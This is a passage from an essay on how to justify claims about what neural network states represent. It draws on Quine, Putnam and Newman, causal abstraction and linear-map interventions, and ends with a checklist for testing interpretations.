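The edit isn't as clean as Harding requires, because changing −1 to +1 also changes what the unit indicates about the signals. No edit could avoid this, since one number carries information about both the goal and the signals. Harding accepts that in such cases it may be indeterminate which property the state represents. We can still use the task to decide between them, because only the correction about the goal improves the result.

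Harding notes that copying a state from another run corrects an error only if the copied state was accurate in its own run. When the goal is on the left in the corridor, 10.4 per cent of runs finish with a negative value, so an interpreter who uses the goal's position to choose which runs to copy from will sometimes copy in the error she wanted to remove.

In *Representation in large language models*, Cameron Yetman argues that the criterion is unnecessary. His example is a map of Toronto. Someone who aligns its compass rose the wrong way round will reliably get lost, even if the map is accurate. Someone who drives only on highways will do well with a map that has the highways right and everything else wrong. Accuracy or inaccuracy alone therefore doesn't explain success or failure, which also depends on how the system uses the map. He adds that knowledge is a representational state that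 cannot be false.

Reversing the sign of the readout in the corridor policy gives a case like the upside-down map. The policy then misses the goal in 89.6 per cent of runs, which are exactly the runs in which the unit's state matches the goal's side. Correcting the state in the remaining runs would make them fail too. Harding's experiment would therefore find no misrepresentation in this policy, although an accurate probe's output would still not match the goal's position in 10.4 per cent of runs. Yetman is right that the experiment works only if the rest of the network makes good use of the state.

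But his second map can serve as an example only if maps can be wrong. He rejects only a test for whether something is a representation at all. An interpreter usually has the narrower task of choosing between contents, and his conditions don't settle that choice in the corridor case. The unit carries information about both the signals and the goal, and it helps cause behaviour related to both. Counting errors distinguishes the two contents, so it is worth doing even if it is not part of the definition of representation.

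Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, show that the disjunction problem also affects algorithms. They imagine a network that judges whether two objects are the same and gets one pair wrong. An interpreter can say that the network compares the objects and misrepresents that pair, or she can build the exception into the algorithm, which fits the network perfectly and leaves no error to explain. To call the answer a misrepresentation, she therefore needs a reason to prefer the simpler, less accurate algorithm. They suggest that simpler algorithms may predict more, or that a larger system may treat the answer as an error and correct it. Reward plays a similar corrective role during a policy's training.

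The clearest cases of policies acting on false states come from transplants, such as the false memory that misled the Key-to-Door agent. But the experimenters planted that error, and Harding's experiment requires a mistake the policy made by itself. Bush and colleagues came close when they edited their Sokoban agent's state in levels it had always failed, after which it often solved them. However, they edited part of a plan, so the result fits a bad instruction as well as it fits a false description.

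### Quine and Putnam on the parts of a content

Even if a proposed content allows for error, other contents may fit all the evidence equally well. W. V. Quine argued in *Word and Object* (1960) that translation always faces this problem. He imagined a linguist who hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past and translates the word as "rabbit". But wherever there is a rabbit, there are also undetached parts of a rabbit and a momentary stage in a rabbit's life, and "gavagai" could refer to either of those instead. She could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but she would first have to translate "the same", and she can do that in a way that suits any of the candidates. Quine concluded that translation manuals could conflict and still fit everything the speakers are disposed to say.

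A hidden state that becomes active near a box could stand for the box or, for example, for an undetached part of it. For whole states, much of this difficulty disappears if contents are sets of possible worlds, because "a box is here" and "an undetached part of a box is here" are true in exactly the same worlds. An interpreter who gives only truth conditions therefore doesn't have to choose between them until she divides the state into parts and asks which object one of them stands for.

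Hilary Putnam made this point formally in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). Take any permutation π of the objects in the world. Let each name that referred to a now refer to π(a), and let each predicate that applied to x now apply to π(x). Then

a is F under the old interpretation if, and only if, π(a) is F under the new one.

Every sentence keeps its truth value in every possible world, although its words now refer to different things.

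Suppose an interpreter divides the content of a positive value in the corridor into a part that refers to the left side and a part that means "has the goal". Putnam's method exchanges the two sides, so that the first part refers to the right side and the second means "is opposite the side that has the goal". The right side is opposite the side that has the goal exactly when the goal is on the left, so both divisions give the same truth conditions, and a table of truth conditions cannot show which is correct.

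Putnam considered the reply that causal links determine reference, and answered that one could reinterpret the word "cause" in the same way. David Lewis objected in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984) that the links themselves constrain reference, whatever words we use to describe them. Lewis's objection seems enough for someone interpreting a policy, since she describes it in a language whose meaning is not in dispute. A positive value takes the agent to the left side, which is a reason to connect the state with the left side. Still, truth conditions for whole states are better supported than the references of their parts.

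### Newman on structure

The mathematician Max Newman raised a problem for theories of structural correspondence long before anyone applied them to networks. Bertrand Russell had claimed that we know only the structure of the external world. Newman replied in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928) that we would then know almost nothing about the world except how many things it contains, because any collection with enough members has the required structure under some relation.

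We could pair each of 10,000 recorded hidden states with a different book, chosen arbitrarily, and call two books "near" if their states are close together. The vector space would then be a perfect map of the books, but the match would be worthless because we used the states to define "near".

To avoid this, an interpreter has to specify the relation among the represented things before she looks at the states. Li and colleagues did this with their maze agents by measuring the distances between routes independently of the hidden states. Those distances might not have matched the distances between loops, so the correlation they found is evidence of shared structure.

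### Matching a network to any algorithm

An interpreter might hope to escape Newman's problem by intervening on the network as well as observing it. Causal abstraction is a formal account of such interventions. The interpreter proposes an algorithm with intermediate variables, such as a running total. An alignment map φ translates the network's state into new coordinates, some of which stand for one of these variables. She then runs the network on two inputs, the base and the source. In the base run, she replaces the variable's coordinates with those from the source run, translates back with φ⁻¹, and lets the network finish. In the algorithm, she likewise replaces the variable's base value with its source value. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs for which the network and the algorithm then give the same output. Distributed alignment search trains φ to maximize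 this share.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test is empty if φ can be any invertible function. Under five assumptions, every network matches every algorithm for the same task perfectly:

- The set of possible inputs is countable.
- Different inputs always produce different states in every layer.
- In every layer, some state leads to each possible output.
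- The network is large enough to accommodate the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The second assumption means the state still contains the whole input, so φ can compute any variable from it. The third means φ⁻¹ can always return a state that leads to the output the algorithm requires.

A small case shows how the map can do the work. One of the earlier corridor policies stores the three signals a, b and c in separate units and turns left if their sum is positive. Someone might claim that it uses a different algorithm, which checks whether the first two signals agree, follows them if they do, and follows the third if they don't. This produces the same turn for all eight sets of signals. Let the map be

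φ(a, b, c) = (ab, a, c)

where ab is +1 if the first two signals agree and −1 if they don't. Replacing ab with the source's value v gives the state (a, av, c). If v is +1, the first two entries agree and outvote the third. If v is −1, they cancel and the third decides. The network therefore does what the algorithm requires for all 64 pairs of base and source. But the policy only adds three numbers, and nothing in it compares the first two signals. The comparison is in φ. Similar maps work for the other two pairs of signals, so three rival algorithms all score 100 per cent.

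In their experiments, Sutter and colleagues parameterised φ as a reversible neural network. In one task, a language model should complete a text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, for the order of the names. The researchers found near-perfect matches for models of all four sizes they tried, including the two smallest, which fail at the task. Models with random weights also matched it perfectly. This goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task.

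The result belongs to a series of triviality arguments. Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that under loose standards, almost any physical system counts as running almost any program. Chalmers answered that the parts of the system must also have the same causal relations as the parts of the program. The theorem shows that this requirement is still not enough unless we limit how the parts may be defined. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues made a similar argument about probes in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020). They argued that a language model's internal vectors contain the same information about a linguistic property as the original sentence, so a sufficiently powerful probe could find the property equally well from the sentence itself.

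Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and still count every such match as an implementation, because the map gives its user control over the network. But they deny that every match is a good explanation. Researchers want to know what a network will do in cases they have not tried, and a contrived map is unlikely to help them predict this. The comparison of a with b is also unfaithful by Ayonrinde and Jaburi's standard, since the policy has no such intermediate step. In a large network, however, the interpreter uses a map to find the intermediate steps, so she needs some way to rule out contrived maps.

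### Linear maps and interventions

The most common restriction, allowing only linear maps, rules out the false algorithm in the corridor. Swapping linear coordinates changes the sum of the three units by q · (s − b), where b is the base state, s is the source state and q is a fixed vector. Take the base b = (−1, +1, +1), whose sum is 1. The algorithm requires a right turn for both of the sources (+1, +1, +1) and (−1, −1, −1), which is possible only if q · b is greater than 1. It also requires a left turn for the source (+1, −1, −1), which is possible only if q · b is less than 1/2, so no linear map can satisfy both conditions.

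Experiments also give some support for using only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues followed a language model through training and found that the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own performance, whereas the most complex maps scored near 100 per cent from the start. The researchers admit that they can't turn this into a formal argument for linearity, and linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself. Like linear probes, linear maps can also miss content that the network stores non-linearly.

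Even linear maps can produce false matches. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with one extra neuron that records whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it affects nothing. Another direction in the same layer controls whether the next verb is "is" or "are". A linear map can combine the two into a single coordinate, and swapping that coordinate between sentences makes the subject's gender appear to control the verb. The paper calls such a coordinate a parasite feature. Distributed alignment search found parasite features in real models, on tasks involving grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

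A related illusion is easy to build in the corridor. Let one unit, m, be +1 if most signals indicated "left" and −1 otherwise, and give it no weight in the readout. The other unit, l, holds the latest signal and controls the turn. An interpreter who believes that the policy follows the majority uses the map

φ(m, l) = (m + l, m)

and swaps the first coordinate. The base run keeps its own m, so the new value of l is the source's m + l minus the base's m. If the majorities differ, this always has the sign of the source's majority, and the policy appears to follow it. Over all pairs of runs, the test succeeds 92 per cent of the time. But changing m by itself has no effect on the turn.

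An interpreter should therefore find out which part of an edit produces its effect. She can apply the part that carries the information and the part that changes the action separately. If only the part that changes the action has any effect, the network may not connect the information to the action. This check is needed even when accuracy across a whole test is high, because agreement under interventions does not show where in the network each variable is, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out.

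### New cases and other networks

A contrived map may depend on details of the inputs used to fit it, so new inputs are a good test. When Sutter and colleagues trained φ on texts with one set of names and tested it on texts with others, accuracy fell sharply. In the three-signal corridor policy, one unusual input is enough to rule out the rival algorithm. If the signals are +1, +1 and −3, their sum is −1 and the policy turns right, whereas the rival algorithm predicts a left turn because the first two signals agree.

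Success on held-out data is weaker evidence if those data resemble the training data, and the complex maps did generalise to new texts that resembled their training texts. Tests should therefore use new cases for which the rival interpretations make different predictions. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a child who can judge whether two pairs of pictures show the same relation, with shapes in one pair and faces in the other. If she represents sameness in general, she should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. If she succeeds only with faces, she represents something narrower than "the same".

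Interpreters can also check their reading against networks trained from different random starting weights, or seeds. They should look for the same content rather than the same units, since the one-unit and three-unit corridor policies both follow the majority of signals but store them differently. Encouragingly, Taufeeque and colleagues found path channels in four more Sokoban networks. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that even a single network can be mapped to an algorithm in more than one way.

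Agreement across seeds doesn't rule out an error that all the seeds share. A map powerful enough to find an algorithm in one random network will find it in another. Similarly, if every CoinRun agent trains on levels with the coin at the far end, training more agents won't show whether their states are about the coin or the end of the level. Applying the map to untrained networks guards against the first problem, and testing the agents in changed environments guards against the second.

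### A checklist for claims about meaning

Most published claims will fall short at one of the later steps, so it helps to say how far the evidence goes.

| Step | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| State the conditions under which the state would be true or, for an instruction, carried out | The claim gives only a label, or no situation would make the state wrong |
| Name the facts that give the state this content, such as what training rewarded | The same facts support a rival content equally well |
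| Measure the information in the state | A probe does no better on it than on an untrained network or the latest observation |
| Edit the state and observe the action | The action does not change to suit the new content, or random edits of the same size work as well |
| Apply the informative part of the edit separately | It has no effect without the part that changes the action |
| Put the state into worlds where rival contents differ | The action follows a signal, a place or a fixed list of moves instead of the claimed content |
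| Vary payoffs or starting points to separate descriptions from instructions | The supposed description shifts with the payoffs, or the supposed instruction stays fixed when the best action changes |
| Correct the state in runs that failed | The result does not improve |
| Repeat the analysis on an untrained network | It finds the same content there |
| Predict behaviour on new kinds of input | The predictions hold only for inputs like those used to fit the interpretation |
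| Train the policy again from other seeds | The content appears in only one network |
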